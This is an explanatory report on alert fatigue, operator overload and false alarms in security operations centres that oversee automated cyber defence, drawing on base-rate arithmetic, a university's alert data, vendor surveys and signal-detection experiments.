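# Alert fatigue and operator overload in the human oversight of automated cyber defence

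## What people do when they oversee automated cyber defence

Automated cyber defence uses software to watch computers and networks for signs of attack and, increasingly, to respond to attacks. The software raises an alert, a notice of a possible attack, whenever activity matches a pattern that its makers or users consider suspicious. The people who oversee the software decide which alerts matter, investigate those, approve or reverse the software's actions, and answer for the outcome. Most work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and facility that monitor an organisation's systems and respond to attacks.

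Alert fatigue and operator overload are two common problems that weaken human oversight of automated cyber defence. Alert fatigue is a decline in attention and response to alerts after long exposure to many uninformative ones. Operator overload occurs when tasks demand more time or attention than the operator has.

### From a login to a decision

Suppose an employee signs in to a company's email from Manchester at 09:02, and at 09:40 someone signs in to the same account from São Paulo with the correct password. The sign-in service logs the account, time, network address, device and browser for each sign-in. Nobody reads these records as they arrive. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of large companies whose systems take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.

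A detection rule turns the two records into an alert. Microsoft documents several rules that could match here for Entra ID, the sign-in service many organisations use. The "impossible travel" rule flags activity from two distant places within less time than the journey would take. The "atypical travel" rule also takes into account the user's past behaviour, which it learns over the first 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. The atypical travel rule ignores obvious false positives (alerts raised when no attack took place), such as those caused by VPNs. These services route a user's traffic through a computer somewhere else. Microsoft runs both rules offline rather than in real time, so whoever is in São Paulo may already be reading the mail when the alert appears.

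Both rules detect an unusual login rather than the stolen password itself. An employee using an unfamiliar VPN that exits in Brazil could set off the same alert. That alert would be a benign trigger, meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate.

The alert then goes to a central security information and event management (SIEM) system, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data from across a network for security purposes. Other tools also feed the SIEM, including endpoint detection and response (EDR), which monitors individual computers, network detection and response (NDR), which monitors traffic, and user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), which compares accounts and machines with their normal behaviour. The SIEM also runs its own rules. One of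 them, *Entra ID High Risk Sign-in*, which D'Haese helped write for the software company Elastic, raises an alert when Microsoft's service has already rated a sign-in as high risk, so a single odd login can produce alerts at two layers.

Before anyone opens an alert, staff have already chosen which logs to collect and adjusted the rules and filters. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that this tuning never ends, because the network and the threats keep changing. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, suggests that organisations consider having certain types of alert automatically open and assign a ticket, which brings the alert to a person.

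Alerts usually go first to a Tier 1 analyst, often a junior one, who decides whether to close, investigate or pass on each one. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in unusual detail. Two doctoral students joined a large university's SOC as Tier 1 analysts during about fourteen months of fieldwork. For a typical alert, they looked up the outside network address in threat-intelligence services, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, used a third tool to turn that machine's temporary address into a hardware address and name, and used a fourth to find the owner. These systems were not connected. The paper calls the analyst "the integration layer", and much of a shift was spent copying values between browser tabs and waiting. Deciding whether the alert was a real intrusion took only a small fraction of the time. The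 study covered one site, staffed mainly by students working 10 to 20 hours a week, and a SOC with better-connected tools may lose less time. Still, an analyst who appears to spend twenty minutes judging an alert may spend most of that time gathering information.

For the São Paulo login, the analyst would want to know whether the address belongs to a VPN provider, whether the account has used the device before, and what happened during the session. Sometimes the quickest check is to phone the employee. If the answers look suspicious, the analyst passes the ticket to Tier 2, whose analysts investigate incidents and establish how far an intruder has got. Tier 3 does forensics, the detailed reconstruction of an attack, and threat hunting, the search for intruders that no alert has revealed. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) adds a Tier 4, which manages the SOC. The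 boundaries vary, and in a small team one person may do all of it. NIST doesn't use tiers and refers instead to incident handlers, who may be employees, contractors or staff of an outside provider. It advises them to rank incidents by factors such as the importance of the affected system and how recoverable the damage is, rather than handle them in order of arrival.

The last step is containment, which limits the attack. An analyst might disable the account, end its open sessions or isolate a computer from the network. A SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response) can carry out such steps from a playbook, a predefined set of actions for a given kind of event. But if the employee really is in São Paulo, disabling the account stops them from working. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that a badly configured SOAR can misclassify ordinary behaviour as an incident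 and disrupt services. NIST accepts automatic containment but recommends that handlers always be able to choose and perform actions by hand. For the most serious steps, such as shutting down a critical service, the organisation's leadership may make the decision instead of the SOC.

### How much the tool does by itself

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. They also argued that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, proposed five levels of AI autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, and matched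 them to human roles in a SOC. For oversight, it helps to ask more concretely what happens to the login, or to the attack behind it, if the human does nothing.

If the tool only sends alerts, the Elastic rule puts a notice in the queue and the session in São Paulo stays open until someone acts.

A tool that makes recommendations does more of the work but still leaves the decision to the analyst. The AI companion that Banstola and colleagues built for the university SOC queries the logs, looks up addresses and drafts a report, which the analyst can choose to use when closing the ticket. The companion's functions are all read-only, so a bad run wastes an investigation but changes nothing on the network unless the analyst accepts a wrong conclusion.

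Other tools prepare an action and wait for approval. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes a Defender setting in which the software investigates suspicious files but holds each proposed remedy until a person approves it. If nobody responds within seven days, the request times out, which has the same effect as a rejection.

Automated defences can also take effect because administrators do nothing. Microsoft places ready-made access policies in its customers' systems, including one that demands fresh multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) when a sign-in looks high-risk, for instance because of highly abnormal travel. The policies start in a mode that only reports what they would have done, and Microsoft eventually switches them on unless an administrator sets them to "Off". According to *Managed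 Policies* (2026), an independent record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, an August 2026 revision cut the minimum wait from 45 days to 30 and the advance notice from 28 days to 14. Administrators can veto only the policy, not its individual decisions, so once it is on, a user whose sign-in looks high-risk must give a second proof of identity without any analyst having considered the case.

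At the most automated end, the tool acts first and reports afterwards. Microsoft lists suspending a compromised account, which is what the login example would call for, among the automatic responses of its attack disruption feature. A Microsoft case study from August 2026 describes a related action, the isolation of a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company. After two detection engines raised alerts, the software spent 102 seconds correlating them and choosing a response, and the computer was off the network 128 seconds after the first alert. The analyst who picked up the case received a timeline and a computer that was already isolated. This is a vendor's account of a success, so it shows how fast the sequence can run but not how often it goes wrong. Staff still have to review the action, and Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how they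 can re-enable an account or release a device once they have finished investigating.

When a team is overworked, the harm depends on the oversight arrangement. A suspicious file stays where it is if the team never gets to the pending approval. A policy takes effect unexamined if nobody reads the notice about it, and an innocent employee may stay locked out if nobody reviews an automatic suspension.

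### Five conditions that people run together

Analysts and vendors often use "alert fatigue" for almost anything that wears down the staff of a security operations centre (SOC). The term covers at least five conditions, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The time scales below are rough and vary from person to person.

| Condition | Time scale | Typical sign | What tends to help |
|---|---|---|---|
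| Alert fatigue | Days to months of exposure to a noisy source | The analyst closes a familiar type of alert without opening the evidence | Fewer, more informative alerts |
| Operator overload | Minutes to hours, while demand exceeds capacity | The queue grows and some alerts get no decision | Fewer simultaneous tasks, more staff, an agreed order of priority |
| Vigilance decrement | Within a single watch, often the first half-hour | The operator misses a rare signal on a quiet screen | Breaks and rotation |
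| Acute stress | Seconds to hours around a threatening event | Attention narrows to one screen or one explanation | Rehearsal, checklists, a colleague who keeps the wider view |
| Burnout | Months to years | Exhaustion, cynicism, resignations | Changes to staffing, hours and the job itself |

Overload and vigilance decrement (the fall in detection of rare signals as time on watch increases) have nearly opposite causes. Vigilance decrement can occur on a night when almost nothing happens, and adding staff to watch the same quiet screen will not prevent it. Alert fatigue is learned. An analyst who has closed two hundred harmless travel alerts will still expect the next one to be harmless after a restful weekend, because the rule that triggers them has not changed. Any of these problems can lead to burnout if it lasts long enough, but by then a better rule may come too late to keep analysts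 who have already decided to leave.

Stress is the least straightforward of the five. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) summarise the psychological research in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, noting that moderate stress helps performance, while overwhelming stress narrows attention and impairs working memory and judgement. A calm analyst is therefore not necessarily doing better during a real intrusion than a tense one.

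Even careful definitions do not clearly separate alert fatigue from related problems. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue as emerging when at least one of three quantities passes a limit set by the site: the share of alerts that receive no decision, the share of benign alerts that analysts wrongly label malicious, and the loss of accuracy since the start of the shift. A SOC can record all three, which is an advantage over asking analysts how tired they feel. But a team that is too small will leave alerts undecided even if every analyst trusts every alert, and accuracy can fall over a shift through tiredness or vigilance decrement. The definition detects problems reliably enough, but a manager cannot tell from it whether to fix the rules, hire people or change the rota.

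### Ignoring a correct tool, accepting a wrong one

Oversight can fail in two opposite ways. In the first, people ignore a tool that is right. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach of the American retailer Target, where a vendor's product raised alerts but the defenders missed the attack in the noise. Conklin and colleagues describe how operators can come to ignore alerts, using the example of a submarine technician who monitors a security display for nearly a thousand networked devices. The technician can fix the cause of some alerts, but others have to wait for a depot on shore, and some have been there since the system was installed and will never clear. The technician learns to treat the display as background, which is reasonable given its history until an intruder appears on it. The paper presents a design concept and reports no trial, so the example illustrates how this could happen but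 does not measure the effect.

The second failure is automation bias, in which people accept a wrong automated judgement, including silence or an "all clear", without enough checking. An analyst might approve a report that attributes the São Paulo login to a VPN when the address belongs to a thief. Errors are harder to notice when the tool is silent, because there is no alert to review. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that a SIEM with incomplete data or insensitive rules will miss real attacks, and that teams may still come to rely on its alerting.

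Efforts to reduce operator overload can increase complacency. Conklin and colleagues want software to handle more alerts by itself when the operator is busy, which would spare the operator many unimportant alerts. They concede that this could also train the operator to rubber-stamp whatever the software decides, and that complacency grows under the same heavy workload the design is meant to relieve.

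### A second job: flying a spacecraft

Security is the main job in a SOC, but in satellite ground control it competes with operating the spacecraft. The ground segment consists of the antennas, networks, computers and staff on Earth that control satellites. Its operators send commands, check the spacecraft's health and collect its data, often within contact windows, the limited periods when a ground station can communicate with a satellite. If the odd login involves an account on the computer sending those commands, investigating it takes attention away from the spacecraft, and isolating the computer may stop both the intruder and the mission's own commands. Waiting until the satellite is out of reach protects the schedule but gives the intruder more time. Conklin and colleagues say their argument about submarines should also apply to settings such as satellite and spacecraft operations,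 because there too the surroundings drive the operator's workload and communication is intermittent.

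## Why most security alerts are false

Only a tiny share of the events that security tools examine are real attacks. Because this share, called the base rate, is so low, even an accurate tool can raise more false alerts than true ones. An analyst who opens an alert about a login from São Paulo would want to know how often such alerts are correct. That frequency, called precision, depends on both the base rate and the quality of the tool.

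### From base rate to precision

Suppose a tool examines 1,000,000 events a day and 100 of them are malicious, a base rate of one in 10,000. The tool raises an alert on 99% of the malicious events (its detection rate) and on only 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Because there are 999,900 harmless events, even this low false-positive rate produces about 1,000 false alerts a day. The tool also raises 99 true alerts, so only 9% of its alerts are true.

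Bayes' rule, a theorem for working out how likely a cause is once its effect has appeared, gives the same result for any tool. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

The numerator is the share of events that are malicious and raise an alert, and the denominator is the share that raise an alert for any reason. When attacks are rare, (1 − *b*) is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0, so a small change in the false-positive rate *f* affects precision far more than a small change in the detection rate *d*. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% leaves 99 true alerts and about 100 false ones a day, which raises precision to about 50%. Perfect detection, with the false-positive rate still at 0.1%, adds one true alert a day and raises precision from 9.0% to 9.1%. For nine alerts in ten to be true,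 the tool would have to flag no more than about one harmless event in 90,000.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert, but people often use the term for the share of alerts that are false. The first tool in the example has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, yet 91% of its alerts are false, so a vendor who quotes the 0.1% and an analyst who complains about the 91% may both be right.

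Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. The example is a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of two in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alerts would be true. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Catching only 70% of intrusions matters much less, since at the lower false-positive rate 58% of alerts would still be true. Axelsson treats each group of ten records as one event, so a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 produces about 100 false alerts a day. One security officer might manage to check them all, but would find at most two intrusions and would probably stop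 taking the alerts seriously.

Axelsson invented the site's numbers because real intrusion figures were hard to get, and conceded that the scenario may not suit every detector. For example, a thief using a stolen account might behave oddly across hundreds of events, giving a tool that looks for unusual behaviour many chances to detect the intrusion. Counting user sessions instead of log records would then make more sense, and the base rate would be higher. The formula holds for whatever unit the tool classifies. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log records while attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

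The same arithmetic makes a tool that raises few alerts look better than it is. At Axelsson's imaginary site, more than 99.99% of the events that raise no alert are harmless. The figure would be almost the same for a tool that never raised an alert, because 99.998% of all events there are harmless.

### What one SOC's alerts turned out to be

Measurements from real SOCs are scarce because few organisations share their alert logs. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses 115.6 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. Zeek, an open-source network monitor, generated the alerts between April 2018 and July 2022, with a gap in late 2020. It averaged about 135,000 alerts a day before the gap and 25,000 after it.

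The researchers looked for the causes of the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards. They identified successful attacks from the SOC's forensic reports and matched them to alerts by network address and date. To identify failed attempts, they used alerts from addresses that a router had automatically blocked because their behaviour closely matched known attacks, excluding alerts with an innocent explanation. Two SOC analysts helped them identify benign triggers, one category of alert at a time. This involved listing the addresses of the centre's own scanners, its outside testers and its ageing systems, and sometimes asking users what they had been doing. The researchers labelled an alert benign only when the evidence was clear, and left the remaining alerts as unknown.

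| Cause of alert, December 2020 to July 2022 | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The first row is a share of all alerts over the 20 months, although Ndichu and colleagues describe it as about 0.01% of daily alerts. The daily rate was uneven because all 1,114 true alerts came from three incidents, and 1,101 of them came from one. In that incident, in November 2021, an intruder entered a database server through an account with no password and used the server to attack machines elsewhere. Each of the intruder's 1,069 login attempts on those machines raised an alert. About 6% of alerts on the day of the attack concerned a real compromise. The other two incidents produced 13 alerts, or roughly one in 1.1 million of the 20-month total.

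Precision at the NCSA also depends on what counts as a correct alert. It is about 0.008% if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. Nearly all the failed attempts were scans, in which someone probes many addresses for a way in. The scans were hostile, but the router had already blocked their sources, so an analyst had little left to do. The study doesn't show how many alerts were false positives in the strict sense, where a mistaken rule raises an alert without an attack. These are somewhere in the unknown quarter, along with unexplained benign triggers, failed attempts and perhaps undiscovered attacks. Most of the alerts were therefore "false" only in the loose sense that they needed no response.

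The benign category is broad as well. It includes 2.7 million alerts set off by outside firms that test the centre's defences, most of them checking for the Log4j flaw, a serious vulnerability in widely used software. Another 2.6 million mostly recorded Zeek's own logging failures and had nothing to do with attacks.

Despite the many false alerts, network alerts failed to reveal four of the 11 successful attacks that the SOC recorded between 2018 and 2022. Account owners noticed two of these four, and other people or tools found the other two. All four involved compromised user accounts. A foreign login is weak evidence of a stolen account at the centre because its researchers log in from many countries.

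The NCSA network is unusually open to outsiders, and the data leave out alerts from individual computers, so a bank would probably see a different mix. Still, about 13,800 alerts a day remained after the automatic blocking, a heavy workload for a SOC of nine people.

### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

The 99% figure in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) comes from one person's remark. The study surveyed 20 SOC practitioners online, then interviewed 21 at seven SOCs for about an hour each, recruiting through professional contacts. Most of the SOCs were in the UK, and five of the seven monitored other organisations' networks for a fee. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. In an interview, a lead analyst said that 99% of the SOC's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at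 them". This was an impression rather than a count, and estimates varied. One survey respondent thought that one in every 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200.

When asked what a false positive was, several practitioners distinguished a tool's mistakes from benign triggers, which an incident responder said made up most events in a SOC. Another interviewee cited rules that detect outdated versions of Java, a common software platform. These rules work as intended, but they produce many alerts because many companies run old versions of Java. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the lead analyst's 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. Their evidence is what practitioners told them, though the NCSA count, where benign triggers made up at least 49% of alerts, is consistent with their conclusion. The distinction may also explain why SOC staff in an earlier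 interview study were surprisingly unworried about false positives despite receiving many useless alerts, since they did not think the tools were wrong.

To dismiss a benign trigger, an analyst often needs information that the alert does not contain. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. Another was misled when a customer's traffic stopped on a Friday, which was not a working day there. A third saw many unfamiliar network messages and asked the networking team at the next desks, who could not identify them either. The messages came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC.

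Analysts at outside providers find such things out less easily because they see only the logs that a customer agrees to share. Some government customers' network diagrams are classified, so the analysts will never see them. But in-house teams also lose track of their own tools. The most persistent "attacker" in the NCSA data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented.

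A better detector cannot solve this alone, because even when a vendor's tool recognises a scan, only the customer knows whether it hired the people running it.

### How many alerts teams say they receive

Companies that sell security software sponsor most of the surveys on alert volume. The surveys collect respondents' estimates rather than counts from their logs, and large numbers help the sponsors sell their products.

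Prophet Security, which sells AI software that investigates alerts, published surveys in 2025 and 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Prophet Security Report Highlights Urgent Need for AI in SOCs* gives the main results of the 2025 survey, and Channel Insider's *Security Teams are Drowning in Alerts, Turning to AI* describes its sample. Kohgadai (2026), the company's director of product marketing, summarises the 2026 survey in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025) covers a survey for Illumio. Vectra AI (2026) announced its own survey, and Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* gives the detailed figures. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) and CIO Dive both describe a survey that the Ponemon Institute conducted for Crogl.

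| Sponsor and year | What it sells | Respondents | Alerts a day | Not investigated | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security, 2025 | AI alert investigation | 282 | Average 960 | About 40% | SecurityInfoWatch, Channel Insider |
| Illumio, 2025 | Network security platform | 1,150 | Over 2,000 for 67% of teams | No figure | Security Boulevard |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | AI attack detection | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% | Techzine |
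| Crogl, 2026 | AI security operations platform | 649 | Average 4,330 | 63% | TechSpective, CIO Dive |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | AI alert investigation | 250 | Median about 100, average near 1,000 | Average 28% | Kohgadai |

Prophet's 2026 survey is the only one here that gives a median. Half the organisations receive about 100 alerts a day or fewer, but a few very large ones raise the average to nearly 1,000. The other surveys' averages may be just as skewed.

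Respondents probably also disagree about what an alert is. Practitioners who helped Alahmadi and colleagues prepare their survey used "alert" for a notice from a single tool and "alarm" for what a SIEM raises after combining several. A team that counts alerts in this sense will report a far larger number than one that counts alarms.

"Investigated" is just as loosely defined. TechSpective reports that an average of seven people handle the 4,330 daily alerts in the Crogl survey. If they investigate 37% of them, each person investigates about 229 a day, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Prophet's respondents said that a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. The two groups must mean different things by "investigate", unless software does most of the investigating for the Crogl group.

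The surveys don't show a clear trend either. Techzine reports that daily alerts in Vectra's surveys fell from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, though teams still spent two and a half hours a day on triage. The share of alerts left uninvestigated in Prophet's surveys fell from about 40% to 28%, although Davison (2026) covered the latest results under the headline *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*. Each year's survey may have reached different organisations, so that drop is weak evidence too.

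Surveys about false positives collect complaints more often than measurements. Splunk, which sells SIEM software, reports in *State of Security 2025* (2025) that 55% of respondents said they deal with too many false positives. Illumio's respondents estimated that each team loses 14.1 hours a week to them. Maundrill (2026), in *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams*, reports a poll of 168 people by the security software company Filigran, in which 26% named false positives and low-priority alerts as their team's biggest waste of time. None of these figures separates mistaken rules from benign triggers, so a SOC cannot use them to decide whether it needs better rules or better records of its own network.

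### Why the tools stay noisy

A missed attack usually costs far more than a false alert. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that the average data breach in 2024 cost $4.88 million. If checking an alert took $50 of an analyst's time and catching an attack prevented the whole loss, any alert with a better than one in 98,000 chance of being real would be worth checking. Even the NCSA's alerts would qualify, since about one in 13,000 came from a successful attack.

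This reasoning is flawed because it treats each alert as if it were the only one. Checking all 13,800 alerts that reached the NCSA's analysts each day would cost about $690,000 a day at the same price. No nine-person team has time for that, so each false alert it reads takes attention from another that might be real. The customer loses that time, while the vendor risks blame for a missed attack. In Vectra's survey, 59% of respondents felt that vendors flood them with meaningless alerts to avoid responsibility for breaches. Outside providers have a similar incentive to report too much. An engineer at one told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts are afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, so they report a great many to be safe.

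Vendors also write rules for thousands of networks they have never seen. Practitioners complained to Alahmadi and colleagues about loosely written rules. Rule writers keep these broad so they still match when an attacker changes the malware. They write some in a hurry when a new threat appears, and nobody has time to revise them later. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research suggesting that unspecific rules are a bigger problem for SOCs than gaps in coverage. Analysts had more respect for the rules they had written themselves, which combined several sources of evidence and suited their own network.

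Overlapping tools multiply alerts. Techzine reports that 69% of Vectra's respondents use more than ten detection and response tools and 39% use more than twenty. Each may raise its own alert for the same event, as Microsoft's service and the SIEM can for the São Paulo login.

Some alerts keep coming back because nobody can remove the cause or safely switch off the rule. The submarine technician described earlier had alerts that would never clear, and the NCSA's analysts repeatedly saw warnings about weak encryption on old systems that were difficult to change. One interviewee in Alahmadi and colleagues' study had a customer that apparently sells folding tables. Every sale raised an alert because the order contained the words "drop table", which are also a database command attackers use to destroy data. The SOC could not turn the rule off because a real attack would contain the same words.

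Switching off a noisy rule can be sensible if it has never found anything, but teams also do it because they lack the staff to investigate its alerts. In Prophet's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents had disabled a rule for this reason or said they might, and 60% said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter.

Successful rules also add to the number of alerts. After an intruder used a stolen NCSA account to mine cryptocurrency without setting off a network alert, the SOC wrote a rule to detect mining. The rule later caught someone mining Bitcoin from an internal account, raising one alert on a day when the SOC received 24,921.

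## How repeated false alarms change what people notice

An analyst who has closed hundreds of harmless travel alerts might miss the real one for either of two reasons. The analyst may have become worse at telling a thief in São Paulo from an employee on a VPN, or may be as good at it as ever but now want stronger evidence before calling anything an attack. The result is the same missed attack, but signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s from work on radar, offers a way to separate the two explanations.

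### Worse judgement or greater reluctance

The theory assumes that each alert leaves the analyst with an impression of how suspicious it is. Real attacks look more suspicious on average than harmless activity, but the two overlap, so the analyst needs a threshold and escalates whatever lies above it. The hit rate *H* is the share of real attacks that the analyst escalates. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless alerts that the analyst escalates, so here it describes the person and not the tool. These two rates give the analyst's sensitivity, *d′*, and criterion, *c*:

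$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -0.5\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.9) is 1.28 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28. A *d′* of 0 means the analyst is guessing, and a larger value means better discrimination. A *c* of 0 is a neutral threshold, and a positive value means the analyst is reluctant to call something an attack.

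Suppose a new analyst escalates 90% of real attacks and 10% of harmless alerts. Then *d′* is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and *c* is 0. Six months later the same analyst escalates 70% of real attacks and 3% of harmless alerts. Now *z*(*H*) is 0.52 and *z*(*F*) is −1.88, so *d′* is about 2.4 and *c* about 0.68. The analyst misses three times as many attacks as before but discriminates almost as well. If *d′* had not changed, the stricter threshold would have lowered the hit rate to about 75%. Greater reluctance to escalate therefore accounts for roughly 15 of the 20 lost percentage points, and worse discrimination for the other five.

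Teaching this analyst to recognise attacks would recover little of the loss. A manager who counts only missed attacks cannot tell this, because the calculation also depends on *F*. Few SOCs know *H* either, because they cannot count attacks that went undetected. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments, where the researchers know the right answers.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond more slowly or less often to alerts from a source that has often been wrong. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) reviews earlier experiments in which participants were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. They responded to roughly that share of its alarms. Participants who couldn't check the alarms tended to obey them all or ignore them all, while those who could check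 took longer over each one.

Because the effect is specific to an alert's source, a SOC could test for it by giving an analyst equally suspicious alerts from a trusted tool and a distrusted one within the same hour. If the analyst responded slowly or dismissively only to the distrusted tool's alerts, tiredness and the general rarity of attacks could not explain the difference.

Layman and Roden ran an experiment with alerts much like the São Paulo one. They recruited 52 people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington and analysed the results of 51. Each alert showed two cities, the successful and failed logins from each, the type of internet provider, the hours between logins and the likelihood that the user was on a VPN. Participants could consult a playbook with typical travel times and advice on judging alerts, then chose whether to escalate. One group saw 25 real attacks among 50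 alerts and the other saw only seven, so 86% of the second group's alerts were false. Nobody told the participants how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

| Measure | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Real attacks escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were correct, median | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct, median | 74% | 76% |
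| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The groups did not differ significantly in how many attacks they detected, although with only seven real attacks in the second group, one miss lowered a participant's detection rate by 14 percentage points. The group averages suggest that a much smaller share of the second group's escalations was correct because it had more harmless alerts (43, against 25 in the first group), not because its judgement was worse. The paper suggests that the first group had become better at recognising which alerts to let go, but the averages imply that the first group escalated about 28% of its harmless alerts and the second about 23%. If the second group had judged exactly as the first did, only about 31% of its escalations would have been correct, because a low base rate of attacks limits an analyst's precision just as it limits a tool's.

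Participants spent an average of 21 seconds on each alert when most were false and 16 seconds when half were. But they did not report more mental demand or frustration on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire for rating a task's workload on six scales.

The experiment resembles SOC work in its type of alert and its use of beginners, who do much of the triage in real SOCs. Of the 52 participants, 41 came from two university courses, according to the thesis behind the paper, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019). But every fact they needed was on one page, whereas the university analysts whom Banstola and colleagues joined spent most of their time collecting such facts. The task also took less than an hour and gave no feedback, so participants had little chance to learn to distrust the alerts. Roden gives the second group's share of false alerts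 as 96%, rather than the paper's 86%, and reports that the group detected nearly every attack. Neither account shows a significant loss of detection. A longer trial is feasible because Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, published the test software and its 73 alerts.

Air traffic control provides field evidence against the cry-wolf effect. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may pass too close to each other. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the flight paths around 495 alerts in American airspace. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts or that the controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often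 changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, as Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) also report in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*.

That last detail probably explains much of the result. Controllers already watch the aircraft on radar, so they can check an alert against what they see. A SOC analyst usually learns of a login only from an alert, and needs several more searches to check it. The controllers' alerts were also right about half the time. Other aviation alerts have been far less accurate. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings in the airspace between airports were nuisances. In West Africa, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months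 as false. Wickens and colleagues show that people can tolerate alerts that are wrong half the time when they have a good view of the situation themselves. Their data do not cover the conditions of most SOCs, where nearly all alerts are false or harmless and the analyst has no such view.

### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Human-factors researchers divide trust in an alerting system into two behaviours, compliance (acting when the system raises an alert) and reliance (getting on with other work when it is silent). False alerts mainly give people a reason to comply less, and missed events give them a reason to rely less.

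A designer who sets a tool's alert threshold trades false alerts against missed attacks. A sensitive tool raises many false alerts, but when it raises none, that is good evidence that nothing is wrong. With a stricter tool, each alert deserves more attention, but operators have to keep checking for attacks it has missed, which leaves less time for other work. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested this trade-off with student pilots who flew while an imperfect system warned them of other aircraft. The pilots complied less as false alerts became more common, but systems prone to misses harmed their performance more. A system that produced four false alerts for every miss improved both their accuracy and their performance on the other task. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers can justify some extra false alerts.

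Four to one is a low ratio compared with those in the previous section, so the finding supports a sensitive tool but not an excessive number of alerts. It also depends on the alerts being quick to check. In the air traffic study, Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the system to watch for conflicts but doubted its alerts and complied with them less.

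An analyst could also distrust a tool's alerts and still trust its silence too much. Someone who closes travel alerts unread may still assume that no account has been stolen when the screen is quiet. The NCSA's undetected account compromises show that this mistake is dangerous.

### Rare attacks are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. This low-prevalence effect depends on how often real attacks turn up among the things a person examines, so it can occur without an unreliable alarm or a long history of false alarms.

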